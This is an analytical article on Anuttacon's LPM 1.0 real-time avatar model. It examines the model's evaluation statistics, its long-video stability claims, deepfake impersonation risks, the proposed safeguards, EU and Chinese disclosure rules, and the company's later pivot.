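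The LPM 1.0 paper also doesn't name the GPU, the chip that runs the model. The 350-millisecond figure is for a single GPU and depends partly on FlashAttention-4, software that speeds up attention. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues designed this software for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 (*FlashAttention-4*, 2026). This suggests a recent, expensive chip, but the GPU may be older, because Dao-AILab's *Flash Attention CUTE (CUDA Template Engine) implementation* also supports the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

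The total number of GPUs is unknown too. The backbone and refiner run at the same time, so each probably has its own GPU. The decoder shares its resources with the sound and text encoders and may occupy a third GPU. One conversation would then need two or three GPUs continuously, even while the character is idle, because the model also has to generate idle movement. Without the type and number of chips, nobody outside the company can calculate what an hour of conversation costs.

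Other teams publish such details. Avatar-Forever's developers report 27.2 frames per second on one H100, including decoding, and *Vorch-Streamer* (2026) reports 27.12 on one H200 for a system with 22.8 billion parameters. Outsiders can't take their own measurements of Online LPM because, according to The Decoder, the model's developers don't plan to release its weights, its code or a public demo.

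## What the tests show, and what the 45-minute claim rests on

Anuttacon's developers tested LPM 1.0 mainly by having people judge its videos. This was sensible, because bad videos can get good automatic scores. When Huang and colleagues compared Live Avatar with other systems on videos longer than five minutes, one of them, OmniAvatar, got the best lip-sync scores even though its characters no longer looked like the original picture.

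The raters preferred LPM 1.0 to all four rivals discussed below, but compared it with them only on speaking. The developers published no scores for how well the video keeps its quality over time.

### LPM-Bench and its raters

The developers built their own set of 1,000 test cases, LPM-Bench, in five groups.

| Group | Approximate number of cases | What the cases cover |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 400 | Speech, singing, gestures and 78 emotions |
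| Listening | 200 | Silent reactions to another person's voice |
| Conversation | 200 | Switching between speaking and listening |
| Human motion | 100 | Whole-body movement and handling objects |
| Character styles | 100 | Photographic, anime, 3D and artistic characters |

Each test case has an opening picture, reference images, written directions and sound. Most of the recordings last 5 to 180 seconds. Another 10% of the benchmark is singing, speech and conversation lasting three minutes to an hour.

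For most of the results, the developers had three independent raters compare pairs of videos in Good/Same/Bad tests, with the majority deciding each pair. Raters judged which video looked more like a real person overall. They also separately compared the videos on movement, consistency of identity, how closely they followed written directions, and how well the sound matched the picture.

Majority voting reduces the effect of one careless rater, but it also widens leads. If each of the three raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing video A and nobody chooses "same", A wins the majority about 65% of the time. The raters can also give three different answers, and the developers don't explain how they settled such cases. They also don't say who the raters were or whether the raters knew which system had made each video.

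Teams in this field commonly test their models on benchmarks they built themselves. *Reality Check* (2026), a study of how an avatar's appearance affects ratings of its gestures, notes that the field still has no standard for evaluating generated gestures. The choice of test can greatly affect a model's score. Huang and colleagues gave Live Avatar an image-quality score of 4.76 on their own long videos. Shen and colleagues, who developed the rival SoulX-FlashTalk, gave it 3.06 on theirs, using the same scoring program.

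LPM-Bench could favour LPM 1.0 even if the raters were fair, because the developers chose cases that test abilities they designed the model to have, such as emotional acting and following detailed written directions.

### Four rivals, compared only on speaking

The developers compared Base LPM at 720p with two offline models, and Online LPM at 480p with two live ones. The first three columns of figures below are the overall results in *LPM-1.0*, and the last is calculated from them.

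| Comparison | LPM better | Same | Rival better | LPM's share of wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base LPM and KlingAvatar 2.0 | 64.3% | 11.3% | 24.4% | 72% |
| Base LPM and OmniHuman-1.5 | 42.5% | 30.1% | 27.5% | 61% |
| Online LPM and Live Avatar | 82.5% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 87% |
| Online LPM and SoulX-FlashTalk | 64.1% | 20.7% | 15.2% | 81% |

The Live Avatar figures add up to 100.5%, which is more than rounding could produce, so at least one of them must be wrong, but an error of half a point would not change the result.

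Raters preferred Base LPM to OmniHuman-1.5 in 42.5% of the pairs, preferred OmniHuman-1.5 in 27.5%, and called the other 30% ties. Base LPM therefore won about 61% of the pairs in which raters found a difference, but the 42.5% is the better guide to how often a viewer would prefer its video.

A sign test can show whether a lead like this might be luck. It ignores the ties and calculates how often fair coin tosses, one for each remaining pair, would split at least as unevenly. The result depends on the number of pairs, but the developers don't report that number or any confidence intervals.

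The smallest sample that fits all three rounded OmniHuman-1.5 percentages is 153 pairs, with 65 wins, 46 ties and 42 losses for Base LPM. Leaving out the ties, coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead, and it would be even less likely if a larger sample gave the same percentages. The other three leads are much wider.

The sign test only addresses luck, and can't show whether another set of cases would give the same ranking. In its tests, Kuaishou scores a model by dividing wins plus ties by losses plus ties. By that formula, Base LPM scored 2.12 against KlingAvatar 2.0 and 1.26 against OmniHuman-1.5 on LPM-Bench, so OmniHuman-1.5 was the stronger opponent there. In Kuaishou's test, however, KlingAvatar 2.0 beat OmniHuman-1.5 with a score of 1.94. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the cases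 and raters differed, but they are a reason not to rely on either company's benchmark alone.

The developers report that Base LPM had its largest leads on identity, where raters preferred it in 58.5% of pairs, and on following written directions, where they preferred it in 55.7%. The results were closer on matching sound and picture. The developers write that KlingAvatar 2.0 made skin darker and too smooth, and moved the mouth too little during emotional speech. They write that OmniHuman-1.5 sometimes changed the face or its colours after a head movement, exaggerated the lips, or responded to background sounds.

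Raters preferred Online LPM to SoulX-FlashTalk for movement, following written directions and matching sound to picture, but they preferred SoulX-FlashTalk for keeping the character's identity consistent. The developers say this is because SoulX-FlashTalk's characters mostly face the camera and move little, which makes it easier to keep a face the same.

Shen and colleagues' own tests support this explanation. Ditto, which repaints only the face and leaves the rest of the picture still, scored 99.80 for keeping the subject consistent, ahead of SoulX-FlashTalk's 99.22. A photograph would presumably score even higher. Raters still chose Online LPM overall, so they seem to have cared more about lively behaviour than about small changes in appearance.

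Online LPM, the version that runs in real time, lost to SoulX-FlashTalk on identity, one of the four qualities. This contradicts the LPM 1.0 paper's abstract, where the developers write that the model achieves state-of-the-art results "across all evaluated dimensions" while running in real time.

The developers write that both videos in a pair came from the same input, but they don't say whether LPM 1.0 also received its extra reference images. If it did, part of its lead over the other systems on identity could have come from having more information about the character.

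LPM 1.0's developers also don't give the picture size they used for the rival live models. Live Avatar's developers ran it at 720 by 400 pixels, and SoulX-FlashTalk's developers ran theirs at 720 by 416. If Online LPM's 480p video was 832 by 480, it had at least a third more pixels than either of those sizes, which may have helped it look more realistic.

The tests compared LPM 1.0 with outside systems only on speaking, which is their most important limit. The developers tested listening and conversation only within their own project, without any of the earlier interactive systems. The ratings are good evidence that LPM 1.0 generates strong talking characters, but they provide no evidence that its characters listen better than any rival's, even though listening is central to the developers' case for the model.

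### What changes in the live version

The developers also compared Online LPM with Base LPM, both at 480p. When the character was listening, raters preferred Base LPM's movement in 40% of pairs and Online LPM's in 12%. In conversation, they preferred Online LPM on identity in 48% of pairs and Base LPM in 10%.

The developers again don't report the number of pairs, but the percentages allow an estimate. For listening and conversation, figures such as 6%, 10% and 48% fit samples of 50 pairs each. For speaking, 10.3%, 29.0% and 84.1% correspond to 11, 31 and 90 out of 107. These are the smallest samples that fit, but twice as many pairs would fit too. If these estimates are right, the developers used about a quarter of the cases in each of the three groups.

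The table converts the percentages to numbers of pairs and applies a sign test to each result.

| Situation and quality | Online LPM better | Base LPM better | Same | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking, movement | 31 | 11 | 65 | 0.3% |
| Speaking, identity | 25 | 37 | 45 | 16% |
| Listening, movement | 6 | 20 | 24 | 0.9% |
| Listening, sound and picture | 3 | 3 | 44 | 100% |
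| Conversation, identity | 24 | 5 | 21 | 0.05% |
| Conversation, movement | 8 | 12 | 30 | 50% |

Online LPM's better movement when speaking, weaker movement when listening and more consistent identity in conversation are unlikely to be due to chance. Base LPM's lead on identity when speaking could easily be due to chance with 107 pairs. With 214 pairs and the same percentages, the probability of a lead this large arising by chance would fall to about 4%, so the difference may still be real.

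These calculations treat the pairs as independent. If several pairs showed the same character or used the same recording, the evidence would be weaker than the table suggests.

The developers attribute the weaker listening to the live model's training, which makes movement smoother over time but also tends to suppress small reactions. The live model's three-second audio window may also contribute. No published test separates these causes.

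The result on identity is more surprising, because the live model beat Base LPM, its teacher model. The developers credit the live model's training on its own mistakes and its limited memory, which leaves less room for changes in colour and appearance to build up. Base LPM chains short clips together and has no equivalent training for long conversations.

Live Avatar showed a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues asked 20 people to rate videos without telling them which system had made each one. Live Avatar scored 80.1 out of 100 for natural movement, compared with 84.3 for the slower model it was distilled from. For consistency, Live Avatar scored 93.2 and the slower model 92.0. The gap in consistency is small, but the study supports the idea that distillation can preserve a character's appearance while making its movement less natural.

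LPM 1.0's developers emphasise that raters found the online and offline versions equal in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the quality being rated and the situation, and conclude that live generation "need not sacrifice perceived realism". That conclusion is fair for speaking, where raters preferred Online LPM's movement, but harder to accept for listening, where raters who found a difference in movement chose the offline version 20 times out of 26.

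### A perfect score for listening

In a separate test, raters scored Base LPM's videos from 1 to 5 on the four qualities. Listening videos averaged 4.51, speaking videos 3.91 and conversation videos 3.70.

| Situation | Average score | Match between sound and picture | Average of the other three qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 4.51 | 5.00 | 4.35 |
| Speaking | 3.91 | 4.13 | 3.84 |
| Conversation | 3.70 | 3.34 | 3.82 |

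The last column is calculated on the assumption that each average gives the four qualities equal weight, as the conversation scores do.

Listening videos scored 5.00, the highest possible score, for matching the sound. The developers interpret this as confirmation that the character's reactions are well timed and emotionally coherent. But their definition of the score covers both whether the character avoids moving its lips as if it were speaking and whether its reactions suit what the user says, the user's relationship with the character and the character's personality.

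A character can pass the first part by keeping its mouth closed. The second part is much more subjective, since viewers may disagree about whether a smile is sympathetic or out of place. Raters very likely disagreed about that at least once, so a perfect average is easier to explain if they gave most of the weight to the closed mouth.

When raters compared the two versions, they found that Base LPM's listeners moved better but called the versions equal on sound and picture in 88% of pairs. This also suggests that the sound-and-picture score doesn't mostly measure the quality of reactions, because if it did, Base LPM's livelier listeners should have won more often.

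A motionless character would still lose points for movement, because that score penalises nearly static video. Listening also stays ahead, at 4.35, when the 5.00 is left out. So Base LPM's listeners seem to look good, but the perfect score is weak evidence that they smile or frown at the right moments.

Conversation is the hardest situation for the model and the closest to its intended use. The lowest score in conversation was 3.24, for movement, because hands deteriorated in longer sequences. Matching sound and picture scored 3.34, which the developers blame on frequent switches between speaking and listening. The machine-written summary of the project page, also called *LPM-1.0*, mentions small sync problems at these switches and attributes them to imperfect separation of the two voices.

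The gap between speaking and conversation almost disappears, at 3.84 to 3.82, when the scores for matching sound to picture are left out. This suggests that the switches account for most of the difference, although conversation's better scores for written directions also offset its weaker movement.

Speaking characters often either followed a written direction completely or ignored it, especially if it was about an action or where to look. In conversation, 78% of the failures to follow directions occurred in long sequences of actions, where the model has to infer the order and timing from the wording alone.

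The 1-to-5 results cover only Base LPM, not the version a user would talk to. The test voices were also synthetic. *Reality Check* cites earlier research in which giving a realistic virtual human a synthetic voice could make people like the character less. That effect could have lowered the 1-to-5 scores, whereas in a paired comparison both videos use the same voice.

### Where the 45 minutes come from

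The Decoder wrote that videos of up to 45 minutes "should remain stable". The figure comes from the 480p demonstrations on the project page, not from a measurement in the technical report.

In the technical report, the developers go further and call Online LPM's generation "infinite-length". As with the live avatars of 2025, this means only that generation has no built-in end, and it doesn't guarantee that the face stays the same.

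Forty-five minutes is 540 times the length of the clips Online LPM trained on, and more than four times the ten minutes the developers claim for Base LPM.

A few successful demonstrations can't establish how often the system would succeed. For example, a system that failed half the time would still produce three stable 45-minute videos in a row one time in eight. The developers also chose which videos to publish. The summary of the project page describes them as "single-generation", which probably means each was made in one continuous run, but readers can't tell from this how many other runs there were.

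Watching a long video from beginning to end is also a poor way to detect drift. If a character's skin darkens slightly every minute, a viewer may never notice, but comparing the first minute with the last would make the change much clearer.

About 100 of the 1,000 cases in LPM-Bench are long, lasting up to an hour. The developers could have used them to test whether quality declines over time, by having people rate short extracts from the beginning, middle and end of each video without knowing which was which. They publish no separate results for these cases and no scores by duration for the others.

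Huang and colleagues did publish scores by duration for Live Avatar, which was also trained on five-second clips. They ran it for 10,000 seconds (about two hours and 47 minutes) and scored ten-second extracts along the way.

| Extract begins at | Image quality | Lip-sync | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 4.77 | 7.10 | 0.97 |
| 100 seconds | 4.75 | 7.22 | 0.96 |
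| 1,000 seconds | 4.73 | 6.98 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 seconds | 4.76 | 7.14 | 0.96 |

The scores hardly change. However, the researchers filled the time by repeating recordings of about seven minutes, so the sound was less varied than in a real conversation and the test was easier in that respect. They also acknowledge that their methods against drift rely on the scene staying largely the same.

Shen and colleagues came to a different conclusion about Live Avatar. Their published pictures from a 1,000-second run show its textures blurring and its backgrounds losing detail, while their own SoulX-FlashTalk stays sharp. Yet Live Avatar has a slightly higher average score for image quality in their videos of more than five minutes, at 3.06 against 3.04. Either the pictures aren't typical or the automatic score doesn't register damage that people can see.

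This disagreement shows why scores from LPM 1.0's own developers wouldn't settle whether its video stays stable either. Such scores would be much better evidence than a few selected videos, but a competitor might still find drift that the developers' tests had missed.

For now, the claim that LPM 1.0 can generate a 45-minute conversation is credible. No good evidence shows how reliably it does so, how much the character changes during the conversation, or what happens after 45 minutes.

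### No live users and no real footage

Raters in the published tests watched finished videos, and nobody had a conversation with an LPM character, so the raters didn't experience the delay between speaking and getting a reaction. A character could score well for a warm, natural smile that would arrive more than two seconds late in a live call. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with Live Avatar, estimating its total delay at about three seconds including network time, which they consider too slow for seamless two-way conversation.

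A live study could ask people to talk for ten minutes each to Online LPM and to a version that only moves its lips. It could measure how often they interrupt by mistake, how long they pause and whether they feel the character is listening. This would test the model's main idea, that visible reactions improve a conversation, and not only whether they look good on video.

The tests in the technical report also don't include real footage. LPM 1.0's videos beat those of four other models, but the tests don't measure how close they come to a recording of a person. The Decoder reports that the team acknowledges visible artifacts in its videos, and that a quantitative analysis confirmed a noticeable gap between them and real video. The article doesn't give the size of that gap.

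Without access to the model, outside researchers can check the arithmetic in the published results, such as the Live Avatar figures that add up to 100.5%, but they can't rerun the same cases, add a competing model that generates listening characters, or test an hour-long conversation.

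## Impersonation risk, proposed safeguards and the decision not to release

Because the model can animate any face from a photo, people could use it to make deepfakes of others without their consent. *LPM-1.0* lists this among the model's risks, along with disinformation, fraud and social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or information). According to The Decoder, the team would consider opening access only "if and when adequate safeguards and responsible-use frameworks are firmly in place".

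### Face swaps and characters driven by sound

In a live face swap, software replaces the face of an actor on camera with someone else's, but the actor still supplies the gestures, timing and answers. LPM 1.0 needs no actor on camera, only a photo and a voice, which can come from a person or another AI system. A face swap therefore needs one actor per call, while an automated character could in principle hold many calls at once, given enough chips. Since LPM 1.0 doesn't generate sound, an impersonator would also need a convincing copy of the person's voice.

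The best-known video-call fraud took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the engineering company Arup joined a call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, then transferred about US$25 million to the fraudsters. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from existing recordings. If so, the fake colleagues couldn't react to the employee, and the fraud succeeded with a much simpler method than LPM 1.0.

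One case can't show how common such fraud is, but it suggests that an impersonator may need only a believable story and a short meeting. A character that nods and answers questions would remove one of the remaining reasons for suspicion.

### How well people recognise generated faces

The closest thing to an impersonation test of a character like LPM 1.0's comes from Tavus, a San Francisco company that sells live video characters. Its system Griffin generates the whole person without an actor. In its announcement *Griffin*, dated 1 October 2026, Tavus reports that 48% of participants took the character for a real person, compared with at most 2% for earlier systems, and that participants didn't know what they were talking to.

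The Chinese news article *新AI模型Griffin-Lite在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (杨, 2026) reports that 54 people each had a one-minute call and 26 of them (48%) believed the caller was human. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 61%, but even the lower end is far above the 2.4% that the article gives for the previous system. The new system can work from a single reference photo.

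The participants judged whether the caller was human, not whether it was someone they knew. Impersonating a colleague is harder, because the victim may remember how that colleague talks and what they discussed last week. A minute is also a short time to judge, and Tavus has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that people will notice a generated caller. LPM 1.0 has had no comparable test, so the 48% can't be applied to it.

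People miss many fakes even in recorded video, which they can inspect more carefully than a call. For *DF26* (2026), researchers asked volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to label 30 videos each as real or fake. Half the videos were fake, and participants could replay each video up to ten times. The researchers recorded 232 sessions from an estimated 118 people.

| Collection of videos | Real videos labelled correctly | Fake videos labelled correctly |
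|---|---|---|
| DF26, the newest | 76.0% | 52.6% |
| CDFv3 | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| DSv2 | 72.8% | 69.8% |

Participants labeled 52.6% of the fake videos "fake" but only 24.0% of the real ones, so they were picking up some differences. Someone guessing at random would apply the label equally often to both. The researchers describe 52.6% as barely above chance, which understates how well the participants did. People found fewer reasons to doubt the newer fakes than older ones. The collection includes both AI-generated and AI-altered videos, so the result isn't specific to characters driven by sound.

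### How well software does

*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes software that estimates where a caller is looking on the screen during a two-person video call and uses the pattern to separate real people from deepfakes. The researchers collected data through their own video-call app and tested two methods of making deepfakes in real time. The software was right 82.52% of the time.

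Software that is right 82.5% of the time would make too many errors to serve as a general alarm. If one call in 1,000 were fake and the software were equally accurate on real and fake calls, then in 100,000 calls it would catch about 83 of the 100 fakes and raise false alarms on about 17,500 real callers. Fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct. The researchers also warn that it could wrongly flag people with strabismus, a condition in which the eyes point in different directions. A bank could still use it to decide which calls to check further.

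An LPM character isn't looking at a real screen, so its gaze may differ from that of a real caller in an altered video. This difference could make LPM video easier to detect, but the accuracy figure doesn't establish that.

Evidence from recorded clips suggests that software has more trouble detecting fakes in which sound drives the face. *PulseGuard* (2026) discusses Celeb-DF++, a benchmark of fakes made with 22 methods. Detectors recognised face swaps most reliably and did substantially worse on talking faces and on reenactment, in which one person's movements drive another person's face. The best single detector reached an AUC of 83.0%. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real video, so guessing would give 50%.

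Many detectors for talking faces search for lips that don't match the sound. They need a clean soundtrack, and mismatches become harder to find as lip-syncing improves. *PulseGuard* instead uses the tiny, regular changes in skin colour that a heartbeat causes. Its method needs only the picture, so it could complement a detector that uses sound.

Another defence is an interactive liveness check, in which the caller has to do something on request. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested such checks against two face-swapping programs, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 genuine and 72 with a swapped face. The researchers fed the altered video into the session through a virtual camera, software that a browser treats as an ordinary webcam. They matched each false face to the volunteer's gender and ethnic group, because mismatches in these traits most reliably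 spoil a swap. The experiment ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card, an RTX 5080.

The attack is realistic, but the study was small. All six volunteers came from the same broad ethnic group, and every fake used a live actor.

If a bank employee asks a caller to cover one eye, an actor using a face swap can do it immediately, although the swapped face may break up around the fingers. LPM 1.0 can't reliably follow the request from audio alone. A person or another program would have to turn it into a written direction, and the character would then respond late or might ignore it. Unexpected physical requests might therefore expose an LPM character quite well. The developers report no such test, and a faster model with better control could remove the weakness.

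### The safeguards and whom they would stop

The LPM 1.0 report describes several safeguards but tests none of them. It also mixes measures the developers say they have taken with advice for anyone who might deploy the model.

| Safeguard | Status according to the developers | Whom it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces and voices | Used in all demonstrations and tests | Nobody; it keeps real people out of the published videos |
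| Consent checks and logs | Recommended for deployments | Customers who upload someone else's photo |
| Watermark and provenance data | Built into generated video | People who pass off a video as real, if someone checks it |
| Detectors for LPM video | Developed and released | The same people, if a platform runs the detector |
| Input filters | Built in | Customers who submit openly harmful material |

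The developers made the faces and voices in their demonstrations with commercially available generators. They write that this ensures no real person's likeness appears without consent, but also that it "significantly reduces" the risk. The second wording is more accurate, since a generated face can resemble a real person by accident. Using synthetic faces and voices is a rule for Anuttacon's own publications and does not limit what another user could do with the model.

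The developers want any service built on LPM 1.0 to verify permission before it animates a specific person, and to keep a log that links each video to an authorised picture. They don't specify a procedure. A service could ask the customer for a live selfie and compare it with the uploaded photo. That would stop someone who casually uploads a photo of an ex-partner, but it would be less effective against a criminal with forged documents. The log might help investigators afterwards.

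Checking for consent is harder with fictional characters, LPM 1.0's main use, because there is no real person to give it. A service would have to let customers declare that a picture is synthetic, but an impersonator could declare the same about a real photo. The service would therefore need a way to find out whether the face belongs to a real person.

C2PA, an industry standard for provenance data, attaches a signed record to a file. The record can name the program that made the file, and the signature shows whether anyone has altered the record. But the record is easily lost, for example when someone films a screen or sends the video into a call through a virtual camera.

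An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. In a simple version, software makes half the pixels slightly brighter and the other half slightly darker, following a secret random pattern. Suppose each pixel changes by one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. To check a frame, a program multiplies each pixel's brightness by +1 or −1 according to the pattern and takes the average:

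score = average of (brightness × pattern)

In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative values nearly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the score for an 832-by-480 frame will usually be about 0.08 away from zero (50 / √399,360). In a marked picture, the score will be close to 1, so the program would almost certainly detect the mark even though no viewer would notice it.

Video calls compress the picture heavily, which can erase much of a pattern this faint. Combining many frames helps recover it, and practical watermarks use more robust patterns than this one. Anuttacon's developers don't describe their pattern or report how often it survives compression, cropping or deliberate removal. Even a watermark that always survived would have helped the employee in Hong Kong only if the call software had checked for it and displayed a warning.

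A detector trained on LPM videos could learn to recognise the model's typical flaws, even in videos that have lost their watermark. Platforms could use it to screen uploads. But it might not recognise another model's output, so a fraudster might evade it by switching models. Publishing the detector would also let attackers test their videos against it until one passed. The developers give no accuracy figures.

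Before generation starts, input filters screen the pictures, sound and text for risks such as sexual content, hate speech and incitement to violence. A fraudulent call may contain none of these. For example, a photo of a finance director and the sentence "Please send the payment before noon" would pass a filter that checks only for those categories. The developers' list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't mention impersonation, the risk that most clearly distinguishes LPM 1.0 from a text chatbot.

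The developers also recommend different levels of access, with customers declaring their purpose and undergoing periodic audits. They acknowledge that no single safeguard is enough. The measures complement one another to some extent, since a consent check works before a video exists and a watermark works afterwards. Nearly all of them work only if Anuttacon or another operator runs the model on its own servers. Someone with the weights could skip the consent check, switch off the filter and remove the watermarking step.

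### Licensed access or no access?

The technical report and the team's public statements differ on access to the model. The developers write in *LPM-1.0* that "model API access is provided" under a licence that forbids impersonation without consent, political manipulation and fraud. An API would let outside programs send requests to the model while Anuttacon kept the weights. The developers also write that they "develop and release" detectors.

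The Decoder reports that LPM 1.0 is purely a research project. The machine-written summary of the project page, also called *LPM-1.0*, lists APIs among the things that the team had not released. This matters because a team with no plans to release weights, code or a public demo could still offer an API to selected customers. In April 2026, *LPM-1.0*'s page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had no models, datasets or demos linked to it.

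The safety section most likely uses the present tense to describe a policy for a future service. If so, its claims about watermarks and filters may also describe plans, at least in part. As of early December 2026, Anuttacon is not known to have published a correction that settles the question, or to have released the model or its detectors.

One reason to withhold the weights is that a company can't recall files once people have downloaded them, whereas it can close an API account or tighten a filter when it discovers abuse. LPM 1.0 also combines abilities that would help an impersonator, including live reactions, body movement and long sessions. The Decoder describes the model as dangerously close to infrastructure for real-time deepfakes. It adds that fraud and impersonation are already happening and keep getting easier to carry out.

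That last point can also support the opposite conclusion. If others publish similar models, as happened later with *Licon Live Talk* on Hugging Face, withholding one model prevents less harm. How much less depends on whether LPM 1.0 is noticeably more convincing or easier to use than the alternatives. It also depends on cost, because some small-time fraudsters couldn't afford to run a 17-billion-parameter model that needs several data-centre chips.

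A commenter on Hugging Face raised a different objection, that Anuttacon had started from Alibaba's open Wan model and shared nothing in return, which the commenter called "bad form". The commenter also accused the team of criticising people who do release their work, but the technical report's safety section contains no such criticism. The complaint does not identify a breach of Wan's licence, since Apache 2.0 allows companies to keep their adapted versions private. It is instead an appeal to reciprocity, because Anuttacon avoided the enormous cost of training a video model from scratch by using one that another company had published.

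The safety argument applies only to the model itself. Anuttacon could have published LPM-Bench, whose pictures and voices are synthetic, without giving anyone a new way to impersonate people. It could also have given a few outside researchers supervised access to the model to try to defeat the watermark and filters. Either step would have helped other developers, and the second would have produced the evidence on safeguards that the technical report lacks.

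Tavus took a more gradual approach with Griffin, opening a smaller version to selected early testers. 杨 reports that Tavus held back a wide release because the character seems so human that people may not realise they are talking to AI, and that the company was working on a compulsory disclosure feature.

### Disclosure rules in the European Union

The developers write that all AI-generated character video should be clearly disclosed, and they support the EU's AI Act. Article 50 of the act requires disclosure in many cases. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, distinguishes the duties of providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, from those of deployers, who use them.

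| Duty | Who has to comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated sound, pictures, video and text in a form that software can read | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The later date for marking comes from an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the extra four months applied only to systems marketed before 2 August. That period has ended, and iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on 2 December that the marking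 duty had taken effect, along with a ban on intimate deepfakes.

The duty to inform people doesn't apply where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person. This exception might cover a talking cartoon fox in a game, but probably not a photographic customer-service agent. The law defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so an invented anime host isn't one. Its provider still has to mark the video.

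Under Article 50, the deployer of a deepfake in an artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work still has to disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example in the credits. The press report *EU Enforces Mandatory AI Content Labels to Combat Deepfakes* (2026) simplifies this by listing exemptions for such works.

Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. Companies don't have to label content they published before the duties began.

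The AI Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so an unreleased LPM 1.0 would probably fall outside these rules. If Anuttacon offered it to customers in the EU, the watermark would no longer be voluntary. A fraudster would ignore the duty to disclose, but the marking duty could still help because it falls on the provider, whose software would mark the fraudster's video too.

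### Disclosure rules in China

China's Deep Synthesis Provisions, which the developers cite, have regulated this kind of video since January 2023. They require conspicuous labels on generated or altered faces that could mislead the public. Services that edit faces or voices must also prompt users to notify the person being edited and obtain their separate consent. This resembles the consent check that the developers recommend, but it is weaker because services only have to prompt users, not verify consent.

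Separate labelling measures followed in September 2025. They require a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Like a C2PA record, the hidden label can disappear when someone re-records the video.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that would require human-like AI services to remind users that they are talking to AI and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft can change before it becomes law, so the duties that apply a year later may differ.

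The draft's concern with long use goes beyond deception. *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026) describes the reaction to news that Doubao, one of the voice systems that can drive an LPM character, would end its customised AI personas. A woman from Tianjin mourned an "AI husband" she had talked to for two years. She wrote that he wasn't real but had still given her more emotional support than anything else, so an "AI-generated" label would have given her no new information.

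## What followed from May to December 2026: other live avatars and no second LPM

Anuttacon shut down AnuNeko, an AI companion chatbot that appeared as a black cat, on 30 July 2026, after less than a year online. *出走米哈游1000多天后，蔡浩宇的AI远征“撞墙”* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 贝壳财经, quotes the farewell notice, in which Anuttacon described itself as a small team that had made a difficult decision to put its resources into other directions. Anuttacon had announced no successor to LPM 1.0 by then, and none is known to have appeared by early December.

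Over the same months, other developers built live avatars that respond faster than LPM 1.0 or run on much cheaper hardware.

### A game, a chatbot and a video model

Cai Haoyu gave up the chairmanship of miHoYo in September 2023, and Anuttacon dates from 27 October of that year, according to California's company register. Its recruits included Xin Tong, a former principal researcher at Microsoft Research Asia, according to 贝壳财经. The Xin Tong who helped lead LPM 1.0 is therefore almost certainly the one who advised the VASA-1 team.

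In April 2025, Liu Wei, who took over from Cai at miHoYo, explained the thinking behind the new company. He and Cai believed that a large company could never produce something truly innovative. They wanted a model with high emotional intelligence because, by Liu's estimate, half of everyday questions are about feelings rather than correctness.

Anuttacon's first product was the game *Whispers from the Star*, which the technology news site TechNode described when the teaser appeared in March 2025. Stella, an astrophysics student stranded on an alien planet, can contact only the player, who helps her survive by talking to her through voice, video or text. AI generates her lines during play, and her emotions and actions change with what the player says.

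The full game went on sale on 14 August 2025. Some players complained that its safety limits kept interrupting their role-playing, and that it would stop working if the company switched off its servers. On 6 August 2026, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *试水AI首战告负，“原神之父”蔡浩宇悄悄转型了* that updates had stopped, players had to queue for the servers, and only 35% of the reviews from the previous 30 days were positive.

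AnuNeko followed in December 2025 and LPM 1.0 in April 2026.

### What Anuttacon announced and what others inferred

The notice quoted in the press concerns only AnuNeko and doesn't name the new direction. About a month after LPM 1.0 was introduced, a media outlet that 贝壳财经 cites but doesn't name reported that Anuttacon had already halted the research. The outlet described the technical report as a summary of the video team's past year, not the introduction of an active project. Ailing Zeng, the project manager, still gave a talk related to LPM at a Beijing AI conference on 13 June, but this doesn't contradict the outlet's account, since researchers often present finished work.

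Several clues suggest that Anuttacon turned to language models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Cai changed his LinkedIn profile to "Independent LLM + Agent Developer" from July 2026 and moved his location from California to Singapore. In April, Liu told an audience in Shanghai that Cai was building agents himself. 钛媒体 repeats a market rumour that Cai had withdrawn from the daily work of the audio and video teams by the end of 2025. The jobs that 贝壳财经 found on Anuttacon's website were for language-model training and audio understanding.

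These clues make a change of direction likely, but they don't prove that Anuttacon dissolved its video team or gave up LPM for good. The word "independent" in a LinkedIn title could mean that Cai was working outside the company. If the company lost interest in video, that may help explain why the licensed access described in the technical report never appeared. 钛媒体 had found no further news of LPM 1.0 by 6 August.

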